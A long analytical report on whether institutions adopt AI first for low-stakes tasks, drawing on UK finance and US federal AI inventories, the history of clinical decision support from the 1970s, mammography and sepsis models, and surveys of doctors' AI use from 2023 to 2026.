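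How easily someone can check a tool is a more useful distinction. A court can work out a nine-input score on paper and see why it came out high, but nobody can do that with a large language model. The long history of scoring is therefore good evidence that institutions will let a number influence grave decisions, but poor evidence that they will trust a system whose errors are hard to foresee. Of the three cases, only Maven has relied on modern AI from the start, and only a war made its use routine on this scale.

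### Is the high-stakes share of AI use rising?

Two official sources have rated AI uses by risk more than once. In both, the number of uses in the top risk category rose while their share of all rated uses fell.

| | Earlier share in top category | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems in UK finance** | 16% (2024) | about 7% (2026) |
| **AI uses in US federal agencies** | 16.5% (2024) | 12.3% (2025) |

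The UK figures come from a Bank of England and FCA survey that asks firms to rate the "materiality" of each AI system. The rating covers factors such as how many customers the system affects, how much a business decision relies on it, and how it could affect the firm's solvency, so it mostly measures what is at stake for the firm. The 2024 edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, reports that firms rated 62% of their systems low, 22% medium and 16% high. High ratings were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking.

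*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the share of high-materiality systems had fallen to about 7% by the 2026 edition, although their number was higher than in 2024. The total number of systems must therefore have grown by a factor of more than 2.3. The rise in the number of high-materiality systems may not reflect real growth, because 196 firms answered in 2026 and only 118 in 2024. The regulators warn that the surveys are hard to compare directly, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

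Generative AI explains part of the fall. It made up 56% of systems in 2026, while foundation models, roughly the same category, made up 17% in 2024. Firms rated 12% of the 2024 foundation models high, compared with about 17% of everything else. If those rates had stayed the same, the shift towards generative AI would have lowered the overall share only to about 14%. The rest of the fall must come from lower ratings within each group, different firms answering, or both. Operations and IT also grew from 22% of systems to 31%. The pattern extends beyond Britain. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), four of the industry's five most common uses are back-office functions.

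Firms increasingly buy their most important systems. In 2026, suppliers provided 53% of high-materiality systems, up from 35% in 2024, but only 39% of all systems. These figures imply that firms now rate about 9.5% of the systems they buy as high-materiality, compared with 5.4% of those they build. The two rates were nearly equal in 2024. 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the systems they buy, compared with 77% for the systems they build.

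Firms are much more cautious with AI agents, which can act as well as give answers. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive activities such as making payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers. Banks have used scores to decide loan applications for decades, so their caution seems to be about the newer technology rather than automation itself.

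The American figures come from a yearly inventory that federal agencies send to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 351 uses in 2024 that agencies marked as affecting people's rights or safety, and 445 "high-impact" ones in 2025. Agencies did not report risk in this much detail in 2023, so only two years can be compared. The total number of reported uses rose by 69%, though Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) starts from a lower 2024 total and puts the rise at 105%.

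The definition also changed between the two years. In 2024 a use belonged in the top category if it could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. In 2025 it had to be the "principal basis" for one, so a score that officials treat as advice can now fall outside the category. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories and found that 32 had lost their high-risk label and eight had gained one. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that AI was not the principal basis for the decision.

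FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* describes two other changes that lowered the share of high-impact uses. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects, and only one of its uses is high-impact. Without NASA, the share would be 13.9% in 2025, compared with about 16.6% the year before. Agencies also presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided that they weren't. Adding those back brings the 2025 share to about 17%, so changes in reporting could explain the entire apparent fall. However, agencies may have been right to lower the rating of some of the 110, and the correction can't show a rise either.

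The inventory also leaves out some high-stakes uses and many everyday ones. It excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so Maven isn't in it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to report ordinary commercial products separately, in consolidated form, which removes many everyday uses from the main count. An OMB official told FedScoop that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. Because the inventory counts a tool given to thousands of people as one entry, or leaves it out, it can't show how much of the government's work with AI is high-stakes.

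Neither source shows high-stakes uses growing faster than the others. In British finance, nearly the opposite of the forecast may have happened. Firms were already using models for insurance pricing, fraud detection and lending when generative AI arrived, and they have since added many minor uses.

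## Clinical decision support since the 1970s

Medicine offers a longer record for testing the forecast than finance or government. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice, alerts or readings about a particular patient. Researchers began writing diagnostic software in the 1960s, around the time the first hospitals began computerising their records. If professionals start with low-stakes tasks, we would expect hospitals to have computerised their paperwork before adopting decision support.

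### Programs that went straight to diagnosis

*The iOSC3 System* names three programs from the 1970s as the first generation: one for acute abdominal pain, one for blood infections (MYCIN) and one for internal medicine (INTERNIST-1). All three were meant to help with decisions in which a mistake can kill a patient.

The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds chose abdominal pain because it is common, has a short list of likely causes, and often ends in an operation that settles the diagnosis. Their program applied Bayes's theorem to the records of past patients. It multiplied how common each disease was by how often patients with that disease had each finding:

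$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{findings}) \propto P(\text{disease}) \times P(f_1 \mid \text{disease}) \times P(f_2 \mid \text{disease}) \times \dots$$

In the team's 1971 series, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had pain for which nobody found a cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of appendicitis patients have pain in the lower right of the abdomen and 80% have tense muscles there, while each finding occurs in 20% of the unexplained cases. For a patient with both findings, multiplying each group's share of patients by its two rates gives 0.157 for appendicitis and 0.020 for unexplained pain, so appendicitis is eight times as likely. The method treats findings as unrelated within each disease, which is not quite true and tends to push the program's probabilities too close to 0% or 100%.

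In 1971 the team gave the program findings on 304 patients, recorded by the surgical registrar (a mid-ranking doctor), and kept its answers from the ward staff. The program's top diagnosis was right for 91.8% of the patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a much larger trial in eight British hospitals, with 4,075 patients from before the program was introduced and 12,662 from afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient got the diagnosis right in 65.3% of cases, up from 45.6%. The share of inflamed appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, which could have been chance. Because the trial was a before-and-after comparison, other changes in the hospitals could also have affected the results.

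Four of the hospitals also split their 112 doctors into groups to find out where the gain came from. Doctors who only filled in a structured paper form reached a diagnostic accuracy of 56.7%, from a baseline of 45.7%, and doctors with both the form and the computer reached 64.8%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the form, which prompted junior doctors to ask the right questions. The computer's answer matched the final diagnosis in 68.2% of the cases that doctors ran through it, far below the 91.8% in Leeds. This time junior doctors had collected the findings, and the quality of what they entered limited the program's accuracy.

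Staff consulted the computer in 75.1% of possible cases, but doctors did so personally in only 44.5%. Research assistants handled most of the rest. Of the 76 doctors who answered a survey afterwards, 94.3% wanted the system to be more widely available and only four disapproved of it on principle, but 30.3% complained it took too long when they were busy. The system never became routine in British hospitals, but the US Navy adapted it for submarines, where a medic has no surgeon to call. This fits Bansal and colleagues' formula, in which the value of advice depends on how well the person would do without it.

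MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues began at Stanford in 1972, used about 500 if-then rules. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology*, the doctor answered questions and received a ranked list of likely bacteria, the reasons for each, and a recommended drug treatment. Each rule had a certainty between 0 and 1. When two rules supported the same bacterium with certainties *x* and *y*, the program combined them as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so certainties of 0.6 and 0.4 gave 0.76.

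In a test published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing which had come from MYCIN, a Stanford computer program. They found 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. No hospital used MYCIN in routine care. Hospitals had few terminals, and a consultation could take half an hour of typing.

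INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program from the University of Pittsburgh, covered about 500 diseases. Its developers tested it in 1982 on 19 difficult published cases with 43 confirmed diagnoses. It found 25 of them, the doctors who treated the patients found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in print found 35. The developers concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

Inaccuracy can explain why doctors didn't use INTERNIST-1, but not why they didn't use MYCIN or the Leeds program. *A systematic review of the applications of Expert Systems* reports that medical expert systems in general did well in trials but were little used. The most likely barrier is time. Using these programs took doctors extra time, so *s*, the number of minutes saved in the formula from the section on errors, was negative. Nothing in the British survey suggests that doctors held back because a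 wrong diagnosis could kill.

### The order in which hospitals computerised

El Camino Hospital in California installed a hospital-wide computer system in 1971, but few others followed for decades. By 2008 enough American hospitals had parts of an electronic record for Julia Adler-Milstein, Jordan Everson and Shoou-Yih Lee to test whether they had added the parts in a common order. They used Loevinger's *H*, which compares how often hospitals break a supposed order with how often they would break it by chance:

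$$H = 1 - \frac{\text{observed exceptions}}{\text{exceptions expected by chance}}$$

Hospitals started with electronic patient demographics and test results, and they added physician notes, clinical reminders and guidelines last. The data showed a moderate to strong order, as measured by *H*, which compares how many hospitals break the order with how many would if adopting one function were unrelated to adopting another. For example, suppose 75% of hospitals record patient demographics on a computer and 15% have electronic physician notes. If the two were unrelated, 3.75% of hospitals would have the notes without the demographics. If only 1.5% do, *H* is 0.6, which by convention counts as a strong order.

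Two of the three late functions are decision support, so the study seems to support the forecast. But 2009 figures in the American Hospital Association's *The Road to Meaningful Use* (2010) place other kinds of decision support much earlier.

| Function | Hospitals with it in all units, 2009 |
|---|---|
| Patient demographics | 75.1% |
| Medication lists | 45.5% |
| Drug-allergy alerts | 44.6% |
| Drug-interaction alerts | 43.5% |
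| Nurse notes | 37.1% |
| Drug-dosing support | 29.9% |
| Problem lists | 28.2% |
| Medication order entry | 16.7% |
| Physician notes | 14.9% |

Drug-interaction alerts warn of possible poisoning, yet nearly three times as many hospitals had them as had electronic physician notes, which mostly record information. The order of adoption roughly follows who had to do the typing, rather than the stakes or the amount of judgement involved. Admissions clerks enter demographics, pharmacists and nurses keep medication lists, and doctors write the problem lists, orders and notes at the bottom of the table. Most of the alerts can't have depended on doctors, because at least 27% of hospitals had interaction alerts in every unit without having order entry in every unit. The alerts probably appeared on a pharmacist's screen. Guidelines need a doctor at the computer, and Finn (2010), in *Only 2% of Hospitals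 Are ‘Meaningful Users’*, reports that 32% of hospitals had them in at least one unit, compared with 85% for radiology reports.

### Paying hospitals to change the order

A 2009 law offered hospitals money for the "meaningful use" of electronic records. Payments started at a base of \$2 million per hospital in 2011, and penalties followed in 2015. The rules required some functions that hospitals usually adopted late. Adler-Milstein and colleagues thought this would lead hospitals to adopt clinical guidelines and medication order entry earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Meaningful Use alters hospitals' EHR implementation sequencing*.

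Only short-term acute-care hospitals could claim the money, so researchers could compare them with ineligible hospitals. Healthcare Innovation summarises a *Health Affairs* study in which Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha found that adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 14.2 percentage points a year once the programme began, up from 3.2 points a year before. Among ineligible hospitals, the annual increase went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The money therefore added roughly eight points a year, which is one of the clearest estimates of the effect of payment in this history.

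The programme also produced the best available data on whether a gap closes. *Pre-pandemic assessment* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) tracked two levels of electronic health record system. A basic system covers functions such as medication lists and notes, and a comprehensive one adds several more, including every type of decision support in the survey. The 2014 figure for basic systems comes from AJMC's *EHR adoption in US hospitals progresses but challenges persist*.

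| Year | At least a basic system | Comprehensive system | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 6.6% | 3.6% | 3 |
| 2014 | 75% | 34% | 41 |
| 2019 | 81.2% | 63.2% | 18 |

The gap between adoption of basic and comprehensive record systems widened and then narrowed, as in the invented S-curve example at the start. An analyst in 2014 could easily have concluded that hospitals wanted records without decision support. The comparison is biased, because a hospital needs all the basic functions to count as comprehensive, so decision support could not have come first on this measure. But the definition did not require the gap to shrink. Adoption of basic systems passed half of hospitals in 2013, and adoption of comprehensive ones did so between 2014 and 2019, so the delay was between one and six years.

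### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Clinicians often override the alerts that decision support systems give them. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* examined 7,098 interaction alerts at one hospital and found that doctors had overridden about 92% of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* found that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. If each alert took ten seconds to dismiss, those clinicians spent about 280 hours on them and accepted 1,074, or one for every 16 minutes. That time is well spent if an accepted alert prevents a fatal reaction but harder to justify if it prevents an itch, and itching was the most common reaction listed in the alerts they overrode.

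Clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of other alerts, so they paid barely more attention to the graver warnings. When false alarms are this common, clinicians seem to stop reading alerts closely enough to tell them apart, and the severity of the possible harm has little effect on what they do.

Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. In the study of interaction alerts, doctors said they would monitor the patient as recommended in 33.0% of overrides, and that they would adjust the dose in 27.1%. Presumably some did so, and others picked the quickest way past the screen.

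High override rates aren't universal. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* cites published override rates of 49% to 96%, but reports that doctors accepted between 71% and 78% of alerts in its own sample of 46,212 from Saudi Arabia, with the highest rate in the emergency department. Hospitals set their own thresholds for what triggers an alert, which may account for part of the difference. But when one urban American medical centre switched off its less severe interaction alerts, acceptance rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%, while the share of orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%.

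As with judges and risk scores, whether an institution adopts a tool is a poor guide to whether its staff follow it. About 60% of hospitals had drug alerts in at least one unit in 2009, but many prescribers overrode most of the warnings they saw.

### Reading the heart's signal

Software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs) spread quickly and did a high-stakes job from the start. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and a doctor who misreads one can send home a patient who is having a heart attack. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* dates the first attempt at reading ECGs by computer to 1960. Programs measured the height and length of each wave, then applied either a decision tree or a statistical formula. Hospitals started using them in the early 1970s, and *Isolated T Wave Inversion in Lead aVL* ranks them among the computer applications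 that medicine adopted fastest.

There is no good count of when half of hospitals had ECG interpretation software, but the 1980s seem likely, since by then manufacturers were building it into the recording machine. The software took its input straight from the electrodes, and the machine printed the interpretation on the same sheet as the trace, so doctors had no extra work to do. The Leeds program, by contrast, needed a form, a keyboard and often an assistant.

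Accuracy does not explain the spread of automatic ECG interpretation. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* checked the computer readings of 526 patients' traces and found that about 39% were wrong, more than half a century after the first attempt at automatic interpretation. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* cites a test on 200 ambulance traces in which the computer raised no false alarms but found only 58 of 100 major heart attacks. Such a program is useful for calling the surgical team early, but relying on it to decide that the team isn't needed is dangerous.

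Doctors are supposed to catch the software's mistakes, and *Investigating the effect of clinical history before electrocardiogram interpretation* notes that American cardiology bodies advise against using the computer's reading without expert oversight. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* gives a rare measurement of how often doctors catch these mistakes. In one Swedish region, the software diagnosed atrial fibrillation or flutter in 988 primary care patients and was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors corrected 53 of the 89 errors, or about 60%, which is *d* in the earlier formula. Twelve patients received blood thinners they did not need.

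### Mammography and Medicare

Fred Winsberg and colleagues published the first computer analysis of mammograms in 1967. The FDA approved the first commercial system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in 1998. The software marked suspicious spots, and radiologists were instructed to read the images unaided before looking at the marks. In principle, this made it purely a second check, which should be useful when errors are serious.

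In a 2001 study of 12,860 screening mammograms at one breast centre, the software's marks helped radiologists find 49 cancers instead of 41. Congress had already told Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to pay extra for each mammogram read with the software. Radiologists used it for 39% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms in 2004 and 74% in 2008.

Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of ordinary practice in 2007. They compared 429,345 mammograms at 43 centres, seven of which had introduced the software. At those seven, specificity (the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so about 30 more healthy women in every thousand were called back for further tests. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. The centres found 4.20 cancers per thousand mammograms, about the same as the 4.15 they found before.

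In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues addressed two possible objections to Fenton's results, that the radiologists were new to the software and that they were reading film. They studied digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read from 2003 to 2009, about 496,000 with the software and 130,000 without it. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists found, was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without. Specificity was nearly identical. The 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without the software found fewer cancers with it. By 2015, Americans were spending about \$400 million a year on the software.

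The first trial may have correctly measured what the marks can do when readers follow the instructions. In daily work, some radiologists probably used the marks to decide where to look, so the marks partly replaced their own search instead of adding a check to it. Frequent false alarms also take up attention, as they do with drug alerts. Neither problem slowed adoption, because practices collected the fee for each scan whether or not the marks had helped.

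### An eye test with no doctor in it

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and many patients skip the yearly eye examination that would detect the damage. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. An assistant in a general practice photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

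Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and his colleagues had tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had agreed in advance with the FDA. The company also accepted liability for the system's mistakes. The system misses about one case in eight, and the worst outcome is blindness. But the disease usually progresses slowly, so the next year's test has a good chance of finding a missed case in time. This makes the stakes lower than the word "autonomous" suggests.

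Billing records indicate that AI diabetic eye tests have spread slowly despite official approval, which suggests that lack of approval isn't what holds high-stakes AI back. Kevin Wu and colleagues counted 15,097 American insurance claims for these tests up to mid-2023, compared with about 67,000 for software that calculates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. Even if the true number of eye tests were ten times higher, it would equal only about 0.5% of the roughly 30 million Americans diagnosed with diabetes, all of whom should have regular eye examinations.

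*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found the same concentration among privately insured adults. Claims for AI software rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, but three quarters of the 14,133 claims in that period were for the heart scan analysis. That leaves at most 3,558 for the eye test and all other AI software, in a population of 16 million. Medicare has paid roughly \$1,000 for each heart analysis and less than \$60 for each eye test, and a practice that wants to offer the eye test must also buy a camera and find someone to operate it. Insurers didn't have a dedicated billing code for the eye test until 2021, three years after the FDA's decision.

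These claims cover only software that has its own billing code. *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* reported 16 such codes and called financing the gatekeeper of clinical adoption. Most AI in hospitals has no code, so it never appears in them.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours, so early warning is very important. Epic is the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, with 35% of the market in early 2020. It trained a statistical model on 405,000 patient visits from 2013 to 2015 to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record, such as vital signs, test results and drug orders. Hundreds of hospitals began using the model before anyone outside the company had published a thorough evaluation of it.

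Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Their main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 at Michigan.

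Epic's model flagged 18% of all stays at the alert level the hospital used, yet it missed 67% of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff had to examine about eight to find one. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics. Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the local tuning that hospitals are meant to do, and in 2022 it revised the model so that hospitals could train it on their own patients' data.

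The Leeds program had also lost accuracy when hospitals elsewhere used it, but hardly any patients outside the trials depended on it. Epic's model was already widely used when the problem was discovered. A later survey suggests that local testing is still inconsistent. In 2023, 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had tested them for accuracy on their own patients.

The sepsis model also bears on whether AI use spreads from low-stakes tasks to high-stakes ones. It could not have existed without electronic records, and a hospital that already used Epic's could add it with little effort. In this case, clerical software led to high-stakes software by supplying the data and the sales channel, not because doctors had learned to trust it.

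### Radiology in 2025 and 2026

Image-reading AI that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules began to receive FDA clearance in 2017. *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* counts over 1,200 AI devices authorised by July 2025, most of which learn from examples and none of which use a large language model. In Europe, *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology* found 222 radiology products on a register that had listed 100 three years earlier.

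The clearest recent evidence against the forecast comes from Britain. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports a 2025 census answered by every clinical director of radiology and every head of a cancer centre. In the census, 75% of radiology departments used AI, up from 69% a year earlier. The most common use was finding features on scans, in 58% of departments. Only 13% used AI for staff rotas, 12% for referrals and appointments, and 11% for drafting reports.

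Clerical uses of AI are therefore well behind the reading of scans. The census counts a department as a user even if it runs one tool on one type of X-ray, and a radiologist still signs the report, so the census measures adoption rather than delegation. But it counts the use of AI for rotas just as generously, and a botched rota does far less harm than a missed tumour.

Cancer centres went further, with 81% using AI to outline tumours and healthy organs on scans for planning radiotherapy. An oncologist then checks the outlines. Three quarters of the centres that use AI for this say it reduces their workload. The outlines are slow to draw by hand and fairly quick to check, and the formula implies that AI should reach high-stakes work of this kind early.

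The gains in radiology are less obvious. Only 24% of the departments that used AI to draft reports said it cut their workload, and that was the best result for any radiology use. The European Society of Radiology's *Survey of ESR members looks at radiologists’ practical experience with AI* reports that 22.7% of respondents saw a significant reduction and 69.8% saw none. Measured turnaround times look better. Antonopoulos, reporting for the Radiological Society of North America on a network of 20 centres, found that they fell by between 16% for knee scans and 33% for injury X-rays. Patients may get their results sooner even if radiologists' workload stays the same.

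Figures for AI use by individual radiologists vary too much to rely on any single number. In Antonopoulos's network, 91% had used AI tools. About 47% of 215 American breast-imaging specialists had adopted AI cancer detection, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*. HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists* (2025) reports that 57% of 708 radiologists in 50 countries did not use AI routinely. The first figure comes from a network that had invested in AI and counts anyone who had ever used it, while the last concerns routine use.

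### How long each system took

The table shows the delays. "First system" means the first program that did the job on real patient data, and the third column gives the FDA's decision, if there was one.

| | First system | FDA decision | Half of sites | Years from first system to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abdominal pain program, MYCIN, INTERNIST-1** | 1970s | None needed | Never | – |
| **Computer ECG reading** | 1960 | On sale before device law (1976) | Probably the 1980s | 20 to 30 |
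| **Mammography marks** | 1967 | 1998 | 2004 to 2008 (Medicare scans) | 37 to 41 |
| **Drug-interaction alerts** | 1974 | None needed | By 2009 | At most 35 |
| **Basic hospital records** | 1971 | None needed | 2013 | 42 |
| **Records with full decision support** | 1970s | None needed | 2014 to 2019 | About 40 to 45 |
| **Autonomous eye test** | 1996 | 2018 | Not yet | Over 30 |
| **Epic's sepsis model** | Mid-2010s | None sought | No count | – |
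| **AI marking features on scans (UK)** | Mid-2010s | 2017 (US) | By 2025 | About 10 |

Several of these dates depend on what one counts. The last row starts with modern image-reading AI. Starting with the mammogram program of 1967 would make the delay nearly six decades. The mammography row counts scans because nobody published a yearly count of sites. The eye test's 1996 date is for a British research program that used a neural network to detect diabetic eye damage, 22 years before IDx-DR was authorised.

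Even with generous margins for error, computers were reading ECGs and marking mammograms at most sites, or for most patients, before most American hospitals had basic electronic records. This contradicts the forecast that AI use starts with low-stakes tasks and spreads to high-stakes ones. The forecast does hold within electronic records, where advanced decision support came later than basic functions.

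Approval explains only part of the delay. The FDA's decision on mammography software came 31 years after the first program, and the software took another 6 to 10 years to be used on half of Medicare mammograms. For most of those 31 years, the software was too crude, and mammograms were on film that a computer couldn't use until someone scanned it.

### Payment, workflow and evidence

Payment had the best-documented effect on adoption. Eligible hospitals adopted electronic records faster than ineligible ones. The jump in use of mammography software after Medicare's decision suggests that payment mattered there too, though digital mammography was arriving in the same years and made the software easier to install. Payment also affected which functions came first, since the meaningful use rules led hospitals to adopt guidelines and order entry earlier. Parikh and Helmchen (2022), in *Paying for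 artificial intelligence in medicine*, warn that a fee for each use can lead to overuse, and the mammography software is a good example. They note that insurers began paying for some image-based AI in this way in late 2020.

Where nobody paid for a tool's use, adoption depended on how well it fit doctors' workflow. ECG readings, drug alerts and sepsis scores took doctors no effort to obtain because the software used data that a machine or a colleague had already entered. De Dombal's program and MYCIN were better tested than any of the three, but they required typing that doctors had no time for. A tool that nobody pays for can therefore spread widely if it appears automatically, but it is then also easy to dismiss, as 98.9% of those allergy alerts were.

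Evidence had the least influence on which tools were adopted. Hospitals passed over the Leeds program even after a trial with 16,737 patients, yet turned on Epic's model before anyone had published an outside test of it. Radiologists kept using mammography software for at least eight years after Fenton's results. The eye test reached few patients despite a strong trial and official approval. The pattern may be continuing, judging by the title of a 2026 paper by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

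This fits poorly with the idea that trust builds through experience with low-stakes tasks, because doctors and hospitals rarely waited for proof, whatever the stakes. They did insist that a clinician make the final decision, except with the eye test.

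## What doctors use AI for, 2023 to 2026

For most of the history above, hospitals bought the software and doctors received its output. Since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, doctors have been able to use AI for a letter or a difficult diagnosis without asking anyone. Several surveys have since asked doctors which of these tasks they use it for.

### Three American surveys

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, asked doctors in August 2023, November 2024 and January 2026 which AI uses on a list they had incorporated into their practice. The figures below come from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) and its report on the two earlier rounds, AMA (2025).

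| Use | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts and visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 8% | 12% | 28% |
| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

In 2023, almost as many doctors used AI for diagnosis (11%) as for visit notes, and the two-point gap could be due to chance in a sample of 1,081. Some of the doctors using AI for diagnosis may have been using image-reading devices that predate chatbots. By 2026 the share using AI for visit notes had more than doubled, while the share using it for diagnosis had grown by about half.

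The pattern seems to fit the forecast, except that use of AI for translation grew almost as slowly as use for diagnosis. Fear of harm could explain the slow growth in diagnosis, but it could explain translation only if doctors consider translation high-stakes too. They might, because a mistranslated instruction can lead a patient to take the wrong dose.

The table's percentages also cover all doctors, including those with no use for a given tool. In 2024, 80% of doctors told the AMA that AI for visit notes was relevant to their practice, and 54% said the same of assistive diagnosis. Among doctors who saw a use for each tool, adoption was therefore nearly equal, at about 26% for notes and 22% for diagnosis. This calculation somewhat overstates adoption for diagnosis, because doctors who distrust AI's diagnoses may call them irrelevant.

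### Why 81% is the wrong number to compare

In the 2026 survey, 72% of doctors named at least one use of AI, up from 38% in 2023. The AMA's summary of the survey puts AI use at over 80%, double the 2023 share. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), an article on the AMA's news site, calls 81% the "use rate". The 81% includes the 9% of doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, an option the 2023 survey did not have.

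The AMA's headline figure for 2024, 66%, had the same flaw because it combined the 48% who named a use with the 18% who were unsure. The comparable figures are therefore 38%, 48% and 72%. Adoption appeared to be levelling off in the headline figures, which rose by 28 points and then 15, but the comparable figures show faster growth in the second period, with rises of 10 points and then 24 over two periods of similar length.

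Even the corrected figures are only roughly comparable across years. In 2026 the AMA lengthened its list of uses from 15 to 17 and began to include some doctors who had not finished the survey. In 2023, doctors who were unsure had to pick another answer.

### British family doctors

*Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease, Locher and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) through a website for doctors. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) repeated the survey a year later, and *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) repeated it again in January 2026.

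The papers report each task as a share of the GPs who use generative AI. Among those GPs, 28% used it to suggest a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms) in 2024, 27% in 2025 and 28% in 2026. The number of users grew a great deal over those two years, so the share of all GPs who used it this way rose.

| Use, as a share of all GPs | February 2024 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
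|---|---|---|---|
| Any generative AI | 20% | 25% | 52% |
| Notes written after an appointment | 6% | 9% | 16% |
| Differential diagnosis | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| Treatment options | 5% | 6% | 14% |
| Letters | Not listed | Not listed | 27% |
| Notes written during an appointment | Not listed | Not listed | 21% |

The figures for tasks in 2024 are estimates, because the researchers added the question about tasks after the first 200 responses and only 160 of the 205 users answered it. The 2026 questionnaire gave AI scribes, which write the notes of a consultation, as an example of generative AI. That may have prompted some GPs to count software they would have overlooked a year earlier, so the rise from 25% to 52% is probably a little exaggerated. The new example can't explain why the use of AI for diagnosis and for treatment doubled.

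All three surveys asked whether GPs had ever used the tools, so a GP who tried one once counts as a user. The respondents were active on a website and willing to answer questions for a £7.50 voucher, so they may well be keener on technology than most GPs.

The most revealing result in the 2026 survey concerns GP partners, who own a share of their practice, and locums, who fill in at other practices for short periods. Blease and colleagues report these GPs' tasks as shares of AI users. The following figures are converted to shares of all partners and all locums.

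| | Partners | Locums |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written during an appointment | 25% | 13% |
| Differential diagnosis | 11% | 24% |

Partners follow the order in the forecast, and locums reverse it. Access to tools probably explains this better than any difference in concern about misdiagnosis. A partner can buy an AI scribe for the practice, while a locum has a phone and a chatbot. Locums also see patients they don't know, often with no familiar colleague to ask, so a second opinion may be more useful to them. Only 66 locums in the survey used AI, and the researchers could not adjust for age, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

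### Who supplies the tool

A larger survey distinguished between AI tools that GPs were given and those they found themselves. In summer 2025, the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, added questions about AI to the annual members' survey of the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). *How are GPs using AI?* reports that 28% of the 2,108 practising GPs who responded used AI. Of these users, 57% used it for clinical notes and 28% to support clinical decisions, or about 16% and 8% of all the GPs surveyed. Fewer than 5% of invited members replied, which makes the results less certain, but they are consistent with Blease's figures for the months before and after.

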